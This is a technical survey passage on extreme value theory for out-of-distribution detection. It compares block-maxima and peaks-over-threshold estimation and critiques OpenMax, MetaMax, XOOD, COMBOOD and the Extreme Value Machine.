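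For other distributions, the comparison depends on how fast maxima and exceedances approach their limits. The first-order condition is that a limit exists. A second-order condition describes how quickly the remaining error shrinks as blocks get longer or the threshold rises. The error shrinks roughly like (n/k)^ρ, where ρ is zero or negative, so a more negative ρ means faster convergence. The ratio n/k is the block size in the block-maxima method and the inverse of the fraction of scores above the threshold in the peaks-over-threshold method.

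The best k balances the squared bias, of order (n/k)^{2ρ}, against the variance, of order 1/k. For ρ = −1 it grows like n^{2/3}. Eight times as much data then calls for four times as many extreme values, which is half the previous share, and the error in ξ halves. The preprint of the comparison, *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak–over–threshold approach*, lists ρ for many distributions, including these:

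| Distribution of scores | ρ for blocks | ρ for exceedances | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, reversed Weibull | −∞ | −1 | Blocks |
| Pareto, exponential, uniform | −1 | −∞ | Exceedances |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | −1/2 | −1/2 | Neither |
| Normal, gamma | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The last row of the table applies to at least one common score. If the features of a class are Gaussian with more than two dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean follows a chi-squared distribution, which is a kind of gamma distribution, so both methods converge very slowly. Nobody knows ρ for real scores, and Belzile and Davison find estimates of it far too noisy to be useful, so we can't use the table to choose a method for a given dataset.

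When both methods have the same ρ, the comparison depends on the size of their errors. *Maximum likelihood estimators based on the block maxima method* (Dombry and Ferreira, 2017) compares maximum likelihood and probability-weighted moment estimators of ξ, each applied to blocks and to exceedances, for ξ between −1/2 and 1/2 and ρ between −1 and 0. At equal k, the block estimators have lower variance and the threshold estimators have lower bias. A likely reason is that about 37% of the block maxima fall below the threshold that leaves as many exceedances as there are blocks. These lower values give the fit a wider range of data, but the limit distribution describes them less well.

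With a fixed set of scores, k can differ between estimators. When each uses its own best k, maximum likelihood with exceedances has the smallest mean squared error of the four. Its best k is also larger than the best number of blocks. With probability-weighted moments, blocks usually have the smaller error, and Ferreira and de Haan found that exceedances could do better only for ξ above about 0.2. They also cite a rule of thumb from Cunnane (1973) that, for maximum likelihood and ξ = 0, exceedances estimate high quantiles better than blocks only if there are more than 1.65 times as many exceedances as blocks.

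For dependent scores, such as those of consecutive video frames, Bücher and Zhou base their advice on the quantity being estimated. They prefer exceedances for a quantile, such as the score that one frame in 10,000 exceeds, because block maxima would require an estimate of the extremal index θ, and such estimates are often quite variable. Block maxima suit a return level, such as the score that the highest-scoring frame in an hour of video exceeds once in 100 hours on average, because the maxima of long blocks are nearly independent and the fitted μ and σ already include the effect of runs of high scores. Estimating a return level from exceedances would require θ.

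### A separate tail for each class

Detectors often fit one tail model per class, because some classes are more spread out in latent space than others. This leaves little data for each fit. CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, has 500 training images per class, and most ImageNet classes have 1,300. The table shows the number of values that remain, k, and the approximate standard error of the GPD shape ξ, (1 + ξ)/√k.

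| Images in the class | Maxima from blocks of 50 | Exceedances in the top 5% | Standard error if ξ = 0 | Standard error if ξ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1,300 | 26 | 65 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Although there are 2.5 times as many exceedances as maxima, they give only a slightly more precise estimate of the shape. Dombry and Ferreira prove that the variance of the block estimator is the inverse of the GEV's Fisher information. For the shape, this is about 0.48/k with k maxima when ξ = 0, so the standard error is 0.22 with 10 maxima and 0.14 with 26. By Cunnane's rule, the exceedances should still give better estimates of high quantiles.

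Neither fit gives much information about the kind of tail. If the true ξ is −0.2 and the class has 500 images, 95% of GPD estimates should fall between about −0.51 and 0.11, a range that includes tails with a nearby endpoint and tails with none. Distinguishing ξ = −0.1 from zero would take roughly 310 exceedances, or more than 6,000 images per class at a 5% tail share. These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes a large k and ignores bias.

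Uncertainty in ξ also makes the alarm threshold uncertain. Suppose a designer wants the score that one known input in 1,000 exceeds and fits a GPD to the top 5%. That score lies 2.7 scale units above u if ξ is −0.2, 3.9 if ξ is 0, and 5.9 if ξ is 0.2. With 500 images, 0.2 is one standard error of the estimate of ξ. An overestimate of ξ tends to come with an underestimate of σ_u, which cancels part of the effect. In the Padova data, too, the maximum-likelihood estimates of high quantiles stayed almost constant across levels while the estimates of ξ varied.

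### More than one score per block

Ten maxima from 500 scores is a small yield, and there is a sound way to get more out of the same blocks. For large blocks, the r highest scores x₁ > … > x_r in a block have the joint density

$$\sigma^{-r}\exp\left\{-(1+\xi z_r)^{-1/\xi}\right\}\prod_{j=1}^{r}(1+\xi z_j)^{-1/\xi-1}, \qquad z_j = \frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The three parameters are those of the GEV for the maximum, and setting r = 1 gives the ordinary block-maxima method. Multiplying this density over all blocks gives the r-largest-order-statistics likelihood. For example, taking the top three scores from each of ten blocks gives 30 values for estimating the same μ, σ and ξ.

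Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Selection of r for the r Largest Order Statistics Approach*, warn that r must stay small relative to the block size, because the approximation gets worse quickly as r grows. They propose choosing r by testing the fit at r = 1, 2, 3 and so on. *r-Largest Order Statistics for Galaxy Cluster Cosmology I* (2026) reports that the method estimates GEV parameters much more precisely than using maxima alone. The method depends on the observations being independent. Bücher and Haufs prove that for time series the estimates can converge to the wrong values even with unlimited data, and they derive a correction for the two largest values per block.

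A different procedure takes the k largest scores of a whole class and fits a GEV to them as if they were k independent maxima. OpenMax, an early open-set detector for deep networks, fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances in each class in much the same way. The limit theorem for maxima does not support this. In the joint density above, the exponential factor appears once, for the lowest of the r scores, and accounts for all the lower scores in the block. A product of independent GEV densities contains such a factor for every score, so it treats each score as the maximum of its own block, even though only the largest score in a class is a maximum. Bader and colleagues point out that, once the higher scores are known, the next one follows a GEV truncated at the score just above it.

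More data does not remove the resulting error. The excesses of exponential scores over a high level are themselves exponential, with ξ = 0. Fitting a GEV to them with probability-weighted moments gives ξ ≈ 0.24 in large samples, a heavy tail that the scores don't have. For uniform scores, the same procedure gives −0.28 when the true value is −1. The theorem for exceedances does apply to the k largest scores, and the model it gives for them is the GPD.

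### Scores with an upper limit

A score with an upper limit, such as one minus the largest softmax share, cannot have a positive ξ, but the standard estimators don't impose this constraint. If the true ξ is −0.2 and there are 25 exceedances, the standard error is 0.16 and about 11% of estimates will be zero or higher. With 100 classes, about 11 would then get a fitted tail that gives positive probability to impossible scores.

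Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, propose an estimator that is always negative. They developed it for the error a network makes when it approximates a continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, because such an error has an upper limit. The first step is to estimate the endpoint with an existing formula,

$$\hat{x}^* = x_{(1)} + u - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} w_i\,x_{(k+1+i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{k+i}\right)}{\log 2}.$$

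The weights add up to one, so the sum is a weighted average of u and the k − 1 scores just below it. Since this average cannot be higher than u, the estimated endpoint is never below the largest observed score. The second step estimates the shape from the distances that remain to the endpoint:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\hat{x}^* - x_{(i)}}{\hat{x}^* - u}.$$

Each of the k scores is closer to the endpoint than u is, so every logarithm is negative. The result is the negative of the Hill estimate for the transformed scores 1/(x̂* − x), which have a heavy tail when the original scores have an endpoint.

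Junike and Oesting tested the method on a network that prices stock options, using 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each and k = 270. The estimated probabilities of large pricing errors matched the frequencies in the pooled test sets down to about one in 10,000. For rarer errors, the estimates became unreliable because of uncertainty about the endpoint. About ten errors in each test set exceed the one-in-10,000 level, so the test shows that the method works within the range of the data, but not that it can extrapolate.

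Their proof that the estimate converges to the true ξ assumes that the endpoint is known and that the true ξ is negative. A designer who knows the score's upper limit could use it in place of x̂*, but known inputs may never score near that limit, and an endpoint that is too high pushes the estimate of ξ towards zero. Some bounded distributions have ξ = 0, and for these the estimate is negative only because of the constraint.

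## Weibull models on network activations

Researchers working on face and fingerprint matching fitted a Weibull distribution to extreme scores. They used the fit only to judge whether the top result of a single search was correct. Deep-learning researchers adopted the method from them, and OpenMax later used the same software on distances computed from an image classifier's activations.

### Predicting when a match is wrong

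A face-recognition system compares a new photograph with every person in its gallery and gives each a similarity score. A high score means a familiar input, the opposite of the scores used so far. At most one score belongs to the right person, and the others are non-match scores. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010), in *Meta-Recognition*, proposed checking whether the top score stands out from the non-match scores of the same search. Their method sets the top score aside, fits a Weibull distribution to the next highest scores, and predicts a correct match if the fitted cumulative probability at the top score exceeds a level δ.

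They often got good results with δ = 1 − 10⁻⁸. At that value, with 75 scores in the tail, an accurate model would pass a wrong top result in fewer than one in a million failed searches. None of their experiments had more than 508 failed searches, too few to check that rate, so δ is best treated as a setting to tune.

Scheirer and colleagues point out that high scores do not automatically follow an extreme value distribution, because the top scores of any distribution still come from that distribution. To justify the Weibull, they therefore divide the gallery into groups called portfolios. The best score in a large portfolio approximately follows an extreme value distribution, and they assume that the highest scores overall are the best scores of the best portfolios. That assumption is usually false. If 100 scores fall at random into ten portfolios of ten, the ten highest are all portfolio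 maxima only when each lands in a different portfolio, which happens about 0.06% of the time. Keeping only the best portfolios does not justify the Weibull either, because maxima above a high threshold are exceedances, and their limiting distribution is the GPD.

Scheirer and colleagues chose the Weibull over the other extreme value distributions because most similarity scores are bounded above and below. They write that the minimum of bounded scores has a Weibull limit and the maximum has a reversed Weibull limit. Some bounded scores have a Gumbel limit instead. They compared the ordinary Weibull, the reversed Weibull and the GEV on two face-matching algorithms, with 517 searches for each algorithm and a tail of 75 scores. The two Weibull versions predicted failures about equally well, and both did better than the GEV.

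This comparison is the paper's main empirical defence of the Weibull. It measured how well each fit separated correct searches from failed ones, not how closely the curve followed the scores. The GEV also has to estimate the type of tail from about 74 values, so noise may explain its weaker result. The method itself was useful. On 1,204 searches of another face collection, its equal error rate, where false predictions of success and of failure are equally common, was about 10%, against 20% for a threshold on the raw similarity.

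The libMR library computes these fits. Its PyPI description, *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*, lists the routines FitHigh, for scores where larger is better, and FitLow, for scores where smaller is better.

### The OpenMax layer

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposes a replacement for softmax that can assign an input to none of the known classes. It uses the full list of logits, called the activation vector, because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, but hardly those for birds or baseballs. An image constructed to get a high hammerhead logit usually doesn't reproduce this pattern in the related logits, so its activation vector lies far from those of real hammerheads.

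Preparing OpenMax takes one pass over the training data:

1. For each class j, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Compute the distance from each of those images to the mean. Bendale and Boult used a weighted combination of Euclidean and cosine distance.
3. Pass the distances to FitHigh, which fits a Weibull distribution to the k largest. (They write η for the tail size k.)

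FitHigh returns a shift τ, a scale λ and a shape κ for each class. If d_j is the distance from a new input to the mean of class j, the fitted Weibull assigns it the outlier probability

$$w_j = 1 - \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{d_j - \tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right\}, \qquad d_j > \tau_j.$$

For a new input, OpenMax sorts the classes by their logits v_j and revises the top α. The class in position i loses the fraction r_i w_j of its logit, where r_i is a factor that shrinks with rank. Everything removed goes to an added unknown class:

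$$\hat v_j = v_j(1 - r_i w_j), \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_j (v_j - \hat v_j).$$

Softmax then converts the revised logits, including the one for the unknown class, into shares. OpenMax rejects the input if the unknown class has the largest share or if the largest share is below a separate threshold ε. Bendale and Boult kept the threshold because an unknown class that closely resembles a known one may produce an activation vector near the known class's mean but with low overall activation.

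The rank factor is necessary because an image of one class is normally far from the means of all the others. An image exactly at the mean of its own class might have logits (6, 5, 4) and outlier probabilities (0, 1, 1). Without the factor, OpenMax would move 5 + 4 = 9 to the unknown class, giving it a probability of 95%, and would reject a typical image. Bendale and Boult's paper gives the factor as r_i = (α − i)/α. For α = 3, the factors are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so only 1.67 moves to the unknown class, giving it a probability of about 1%.

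With the printed factor, the top class never receives full weight (its factor is 0.9 when α = 10), and setting α = 1 would revise nothing. A factor of (α − i + 1)/α would avoid both oddities.

### An error in the printed formula

The weight formula in the OpenMax paper differs from the one above. In the notation used here, it reads

$$\hat v_j = v_j\left(1 - r_i \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{d_j - \tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right\}\right).$$

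The exponential is the probability of exceeding the distance, not the cumulative probability. It equals one at d_j = τ_j, so with α = 10 this formula would remove 90% of the top logit there. The formula would leave the top logit of a very distant input unchanged, so OpenMax would reject typical images and accept outliers.

In their text, Bendale and Boult describe the Weibull cumulative probability as the core of the rejection estimate, so the formula is almost certainly a slip. Their proof that OpenMax limits the region it labels as known contains the same reversal, with the removed fraction falling as the distance grows. An independent OpenMax package on PyPI follows the text, evaluating the cumulative probability at the distance to the class centre and starting the unknown activation at zero. Later papers that build on OpenMax print the same exponential as the original.

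### A worked example

Suppose a network gives an input the logits (6, 3, 1). Softmax assigns the first class about 95%. If the outlier probability for that class is 0.8, and OpenMax revises only the top logit and gives it full weight, then 4.8 of the 6 moves to the unknown class:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 6 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Revised logit | 1.2 | 3 | 1 | 4.8 |
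| OpenMax share | 2% | 14% | 2% | 82% |

With the factor of 0.9 printed in the paper for α = 10, the unknown class would still win with a probability of 73%. At full weight, the unknown class wins whenever the outlier probability is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the first, second and unknown classes all have a logit of 3.

Because OpenMax multiplies logits, its result depends on their overall level, which does not affect softmax. Adding 10 to every logit the network produces would not change the softmax shares. It would not change the Euclidean distances to the class means either, since the means would also shift by 10. But the logits in the example would become (16, 13, 11). With the same outlier probability of 0.8, the unknown class would get 12.8 and the second class would keep 13, so OpenMax would accept the input as class 2, with a share of 51%.

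Negative logits make OpenMax reject typical inputs and accept outliers. Subtracting 10 from the original logits gives (−4, −7, −9). An input exactly at the mean of the first class has an outlier probability of 0, so these logits stay the same and the unknown class gets a logit of 0. That is the highest logit, so OpenMax rejects the input, with a probability of 98% for the unknown class. If the outlier probability is 0.8, the top logit rises from −4 to −0.8 and the unknown class gets −3.2, so OpenMax accepts the outlier as class 1 with a probability of 91%.

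OpenMax relies on the top logit of a trained classifier being positive. It usually is, but softmax training does not guarantee this. The same weakness affects software that uses the unknown class's activation directly as the score, as pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch* does.

### What the Weibull fit describes

OpenMax selects its data as in peaks over threshold but fits the distribution from the block-maxima theorem. According to the notes released with the authors' code on GitHub, each fit uses the 20 largest distances from the class mean, without the r-largest likelihood that block-maxima theory would require.

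The form of the distribution is a second mismatch. As Bendale and Boult write it, the fitted curve starts at τ, has no upper endpoint and involves no change of sign, so it is the ordinary Weibull. That is the limit for minima, but OpenMax applies it to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult justify the choice by citing earlier work on meta-recognition, so they again rely on the argument from Scheirer and colleagues that scores are bounded and that the Weibull predicted failures well. The argument from boundedness is weaker here because a Euclidean distance between logit vectors has no obvious upper limit.

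How much harm this does depends on the tail. If τ equals the level above which the k distances lie, a Weibull with κ = 1 is the exponential distribution, which is also the GPD with ξ = 0. OpenMax can therefore fit exactly the right curve only when the tail is exponential. If the distances in the tail are instead spread uniformly up to an endpoint (ξ = −1), a Weibull with the same mean and variance has κ ≈ 1.8 and gives an input at the endpoint an outlier probability of 94%, even though no known input could lie farther out. That error would rarely change a decision, because 94% is already enough for rejection in most cases, but it would matter to someone who wanted a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate. The shift τ also matters, because a value well below the smallest fitted distance would force the curve to cover a gap with no data. Bendale and Boult do not explain how FitHigh chooses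 τ.

The name "outlier probability" is also misleading because the curve is fitted only to the k largest distances, so w_j describes an input's position within the tail. Suppose a class has 1,000 correctly classified training images and k = 20. About 1% of the class's images exceed the median of the fitted distances, yet a well-fitting curve gives that median a w_j of about 0.5. As with a GPD, the probability that a single known input exceeds a given distance in the tail is (1 − w_j) times the share of images in the tail, here 2%, but OpenMax omits this share.

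As a result, the tail size acts as a hidden threshold. With k = 100 in the same class, w_j would reach 0.5 at a distance that about 5% of the images exceed, and OpenMax would reject more inputs of every kind. In Bendale and Boult's tests, OpenMax rejected more unknown images as the tail size increased, but above a tail size of 20 it also rejected enough known images to lower the overall result.

### The ImageNet experiment

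Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep image network that labelled about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They used 80,000 images in total:

- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes,
- 15,000 photographs from 360 categories that appeared in ImageNet's 2010 competition but not in its 2012 one,
- 15,000 "fooling" images, which other researchers had generated to get high confidence from a network while looking like nothing recognisable to people.

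They used a tail size of 20 and revised the top ten classes. Revising fewer classes gave worse results, and revising more made almost no difference. The network processed ten versions of each image, with separate means and Weibull fits for each version, and OpenMax averaged the resulting probabilities.

OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network, which could not reject anything. Given AlexNet's accuracy, these differences imply that the plain network got about 36% of the 80,000 images right, thresholded softmax 44% and OpenMax 48%. Bendale and Boult also report an F-measure, which combines the correctly labelled known images with the errors on known and unknown images. OpenMax scored 0.595, compared with 0.407 for an earlier open-set method that applied linear classifiers to the same logits.

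Fooling images made up half of the unknown images, and OpenMax rejected them far more reliably than it rejected real photographs of unknown classes. In one example from the conference version, Bendale (2016), Softmax gave a fooling image a score of 98% for "hammerhead" and OpenMax gave it 0%. For a photograph of an unknown fish that the network also classified as a hammerhead, Softmax gave 25% and OpenMax gave 10%. For an unknown photograph misclassified as a baseball, OpenMax slightly raised the score, from 15% to 17%.

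OpenMax's main weakness was with unknown classes close to known ones. It labelled a subway train, which was not among the 1,000 classes, as a streetcar with 64% probability, higher than softmax's 52%. It also made new mistakes on known classes, such as rejecting a photograph of a gyromitra mushroom that softmax labelled correctly with 99.9% probability.

The experiment does not show how much the Weibull fit contributed, because OpenMax also measures distances to class means, scales those distances separately for each class, and adds an unknown logit, none of which thresholded softmax does. A fair test of the tail model would keep all three and replace the Weibull with something simpler, such as each distance's rank among the training distances. Bendale and Boult did not run this comparison. Later benchmarks have tested OpenMax on newer networks and against stronger scores.

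### Changing the training data or the logits

In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) introduced G-OpenMax, which gives the network examples of unknown inputs during training. They made these examples with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Such a generator is usually given a single class to draw, but they gave it mixtures of known classes. They kept the images that an ordinary classifier did not assign to the class with the largest part in the mixture, and retrained the network with these images as an additional "unknown" class. They then fitted OpenMax as before, with one more Weibull model.

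Ge and colleagues tested G-OpenMax on handwritten digits (six classes known, four unknown) and handwritten symbols (60 known, 35 unknown). At the best thresholds, it recognised nearly 10 percentage points more of the unknown inputs than OpenMax did. They also tried plain softmax, with no Weibull fit, on the network retrained with artificial unknown examples. This did about as well as OpenMax on the digits, so for digits, at least, the artificial examples could substitute for the tail model. On ImageNet photographs, they found no obvious improvement over OpenMax, and the generated images were implausible blends or collapsed into a single class.

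*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) drops the class means and distances. For each training image, it discards the logit of the correct class, leaving K − 1 values when there are K classes. It pools these values over all the images of a class and uses FitHigh to fit a Weibull to the highest few. For a new input, MetaMax leaves the top logit unchanged, reduces the next-highest logits according to their Weibull models, and adds the amount removed to an unknown class.

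| F1-score, DenseNet | Softmax | OpenMax | MetaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.547 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.683 |

MetaMax also performed best with two other networks. The softmax column is a weak baseline, though. In Lyu and colleagues' curves, softmax detects the unknown class no better than chance, which suggests that they did not treat low confidence as a sign of an unknown input.

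Their results also give little support for the Weibull. When the number of fitted values varied from 2 to 30, the F1-score on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.7109 and 0.7114, and AUROC stayed at 0.939. A tail estimate from two values is mostly noise, so a detector that works equally well with 2 values and with 30 can hardly depend on an accurate tail estimate.

The MetaMax algorithm as printed also applies each class's model to a different logit from the ones it describes. The model for the class "cat" describes how high the other logits go when the input is a cat, but the algorithm applies it to the cat logit of inputs whose top class is something else.

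Leaving the top logit unchanged also limits which inputs MetaMax can reject. In the example with logits (6, 3, 1), the unknown class could receive at most 3 + 1 = 4, so the first class would win whatever the Weibull models output. MetaMax rejects an input only when the total amount removed from the other logits exceeds the top logit. It therefore mainly detects ambiguous inputs, and can accept an input that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

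### Extreme activations without a tail model

Other detectors use a network's most extreme activations but fit no extreme value distribution. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, started from the overconfidence of networks far from their training data. They prove that if scaling up an input drives the softmax share of a class to one, at least one activation in the layer before the output must grow without limit. Their method adds a penalty for such activations to an existing unfamiliarity score f. With activations z_1, z_2 and so on, the new score is

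$$f + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_j \max(z_j - t,\, 0)^2}.$$

The threshold t is 1.1 times a percentile of the activations on known data, the 99.9th for tabular data and the 99.999th for images. The formula resembles peaks over threshold because it measures how far values exceed a high level. But it adds up exceedances within one input, whereas a GPD describes exceedances across many inputs, and it assigns no probability to the sum. λ is also set from known data alone, as the average size of f divided by the average size of the penalty. Because that average penalty is small by design, a few large activations can quickly dominate the score.

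The method helped most where overconfidence was severe. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a network for intensive-care records on unknown inputs created by multiplying one variable by 1,000. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 13%, meaning that confidence was usually higher for the distorted records than for real ones. The penalty raised this to 94%, the same as Mahalanobis distance achieved without it. There was almost no gain on ordinary photographs, where the AUROC of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.4% to 88.7% with other image collections as unknown data.

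*XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022) uses literal block maxima. For each image, it records the largest and smallest value entering every activation layer, so each layer's values form one block. A network with r activation layers yields 2r numbers per image, however wide the layers are. The values in a layer depend on each other and come from different filters, so the basic limit theorem does not apply directly, and XOOD fits neither a GEV nor a Weibull. Instead, it applies a power transform to make the skewed maxima and minima more symmetric, then computes the Mahalanobis distance from the transformed values to their mean on known data. It adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to stabilise this distance. A second version, XOOD-L, trains a logistic regression to separate images the network labels correctly from those it gets wrong, including blurred, noisy and blended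 ones.

Berglind and colleagues had a good reason not to model only the upper tail of the layer maxima. These maxima cluster around one value for known images but can fall on either side of it for unknown ones. A GEV fitted to the maxima could describe both tails, but a detector that flagged only unusually high maxima would miss images that activate the network unusually weakly. Mahalanobis distance increases as the maxima move away from the typical value in either direction.

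For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, XOOD's distance version detected 98% of images of house numbers at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images. Softmax confidence detected 51%, and Mahalanobis distance on the full features detected 88%, even though its designers had tuned it on samples of the unknown data. XOOD was about ten times faster than the full-feature Mahalanobis method.

The method did much worse on similar classes. With CIFAR-100 as the unknown data, it detected 32% of unknown inputs, slightly less than softmax confidence did. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, its AUROC was 43%, which is below chance. Layer extremes seem to reveal unusual texture, contrast or brightness more readily than a new kind of object.

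Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, who include some of the XOOD researchers, try to repair this by adding the nearest-neighbour distance that Sun and colleagues proposed. That distance ignores the overall size of the activations, and the layer extremes restore some of that information. Reversed so that higher means more unfamiliar, the combined score is

$$\sqrt{n}\,\log d_k - \log \phi(x),$$

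where d_k is the nearest-neighbour distance, n is the number of features, and φ is a normal density fitted to the transformed layer extremes. The table gives AUROC for the two parts and the combination.

| Known data and type of unknown input | Layer extremes | Nearest neighbour | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
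| CIFAR-100, far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet, near | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet, far | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

Layer extremes alone perform worst in every row, and for near unknowns on ImageNet they are only slightly better than chance. Adding them to nearest-neighbour distance still improves detection in five of the six rows, mostly for far unknowns, but makes near unknowns on CIFAR-100 harder to detect. COMBOOD adds the two terms with fixed weights, which Rajasekaran and colleagues name as a limitation because the better balance may depend on the data. Their largest practical gain was on scanned documents, where COMBOOD made 39 errors on 500 test images, compared with 79 for nearest-neighbour distance alone.

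## Tail models built on distances between data points

OpenMax evaluates an input by its distance to the mean of a class. This works well when the features of a class form one compact cluster, but if they form several, the mean may lie where there are no data. Other detectors use distances between individual data points instead. The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) fits a tail model around every training point. A critique of the EVM led to two more detectors, the GPD classifier (GPDC) and the GEV classifier (GEVC).

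### The Extreme Value Machine

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, start from the margin between classes. If a training point had only one neighbour from another class, the natural boundary between them would lie halfway. A different training sample would have put that neighbour somewhere else, so Rudd and colleagues treat the margin as random and estimate its distribution. For each training point x_i, the EVM does the following:

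1. It finds the k closest training points from other classes and halves their distances. (Rudd and colleagues write τ for k.)
2. It fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances by maximum likelihood, which gives a scale λ_i and a shape κ_i.
3. It assigns any input x an inclusion probability,

$$\Psi_i(x) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right\}.$$

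The formula gives the fitted probability that the margin lies farther from x_i than x does. An input's probability for a class is the highest Ψ_i among the points of that class. The EVM predicts the class with the highest probability, or rejects the input if that probability is below a threshold δ. The unfamiliarity score is therefore one minus the highest class probability.

With λ = 5 and κ = 8, an input 3 units from the training point has an inclusion probability of 98%. The probability falls to 37% at 5 units and 1% at 6 units. The curve is the same in every direction, so the region that the EVM accepts for a class is a union of spheres, one around each training point.

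### Keeping a few points per class

Storing a Weibull model for every training point takes memory and slows down predictions. Rudd and colleagues treat a training point as redundant if another point of its class gives it an inclusion probability of at least 0.5. Finding the smallest set of points that covers a whole class is a set-cover problem, which is too hard to solve exactly for large classes, so the EVM uses a greedy method that repeatedly chooses the point covering the most uncovered points. On a dataset of letter images with no unknown classes, keeping 40% of the points gave about the same accuracy as keeping all of them (96%), and keeping 10% gave 92%.

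Rudd and colleagues expected this procedure to choose outliers late, if at all. But every point must be covered, so an outlier that no other point covers stays in the model. *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines* (Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues, 2022) found that the reduced models were sensitive to outliers and had scattered decision boundaries. Their version keeps a fixed number of points per class, choosing those with the highest total inclusion probability for the rest of the class. This raised recognition rates by about 12%.

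They also made the EVM faster to update. A new training point changes an existing Weibull fit only if it belongs to another class and lies closer than the farthest of the k neighbours used in that fit. Leaving the other fits unchanged gives exactly the same model as retraining, as long as no points have been dropped, and it cut training time by a factor of 28.

### Results on letters and photographs

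Rudd and colleagues first tested the EVM on letter images with 16 numerical features each. They drew 15 of the 26 letters at random as known classes, added up to 11 others during testing, and repeated this 20 times. With k = 75, the EVM performed about as well as the best earlier method, the W-SVM, which combines support vector machines with Weibull models, but the EVM stored far fewer points.

They set δ with a formula,

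$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{2C_T}{C_R + C_E}}\right),$$

where C_T is the number of training classes, C_R the number of classes to recognise and C_E the number of classes in the test. For 15 known and 11 unknown letters, δ is 0.07, and without unknown letters it is zero. The formula needs the number of classes in the test data, which nobody knows once a system is in use.

The second test used ImageNet photographs, each represented by 4,096 features from AlexNet. The EVM started with 50 known classes and learned 50 more at a time, and the test included up to 200 unknown classes. It beat an earlier detector that thresholds the distance to the nearest class mean, and its lead grew as the number of classes increased. Euclidean distance had worked poorly for comparing individual images, so Rudd and colleagues switched to cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle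 between two feature vectors.

On ImageNet, a search over settings selected k = 33,998. The first 50 classes had 64,817 training images, so each fit used more than half of the images from other classes. Rudd and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and suggest that a space with more dimensions has more directions in which boundary points can lie. The limit theorems do not cover a fit to such a large share of the data, so the Weibull worked here as a flexible curve for ordinary distances.

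### Four objections

In the journal paper that introduced the GPDC and the GEVC, Vignotto and Engelke object to the EVM on four grounds.

The Extreme Value Machine's Weibull curve starts at a distance of zero. This implies that points of other classes can lie arbitrarily close to any training point, with no gap between classes. Rudd and colleagues chose zero because distances cannot be negative, but the smallest possible distance may be much larger. A steep curve can partly compensate. For example, if a point's closest neighbours from other classes lie evenly between 10 and 11 units away, a Weibull that starts at zero can match the mean and spread of these distances with a shape parameter of about 46.

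Vignotto and Engelke also point out that the k smallest distances call for a GPD, so the EVM has the same mismatch as OpenMax.

The threshold δ is not tied to the false-alarm rate. Besides the formula above, Rudd and colleagues recommend cross-class validation, which treats some known classes as unknown and picks the δ that works best. Vignotto and Engelke consider this misleading because known classes carry no information about unknown ones. Still, a designer could run held-back known inputs through the EVM and choose the δ that rejects 5% of them, so the missing link to the false-alarm rate is a problem with the published procedure more than with the model.

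Vignotto and Engelke's main objection is that the EVM favours isolated classes. In the example with λ = 5, the neighbours from other classes were about 10 units away. If they were 100 units away, λ would be about 50, and an input 30 units from the training point would have an inclusion probability of 98%, even if all the training points of the class lay within 2 units of each other. An unknown class anywhere in this empty region would pass as known. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) repeats this objection and the one about the threshold.

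Later work on the EVM has mostly changed its settings and kept its model. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) replaced the factor of one half with an adjustable multiplier. A different multiplier rescales every λ_i by the same factor, so it cannot remove the advantage of isolated classes. The paper also added images of people the system did not need to recognise, and used them only as neighbours from other classes. Such images can fill the empty space around an isolated class, but only if they resemble the unknown inputs the system will receive.

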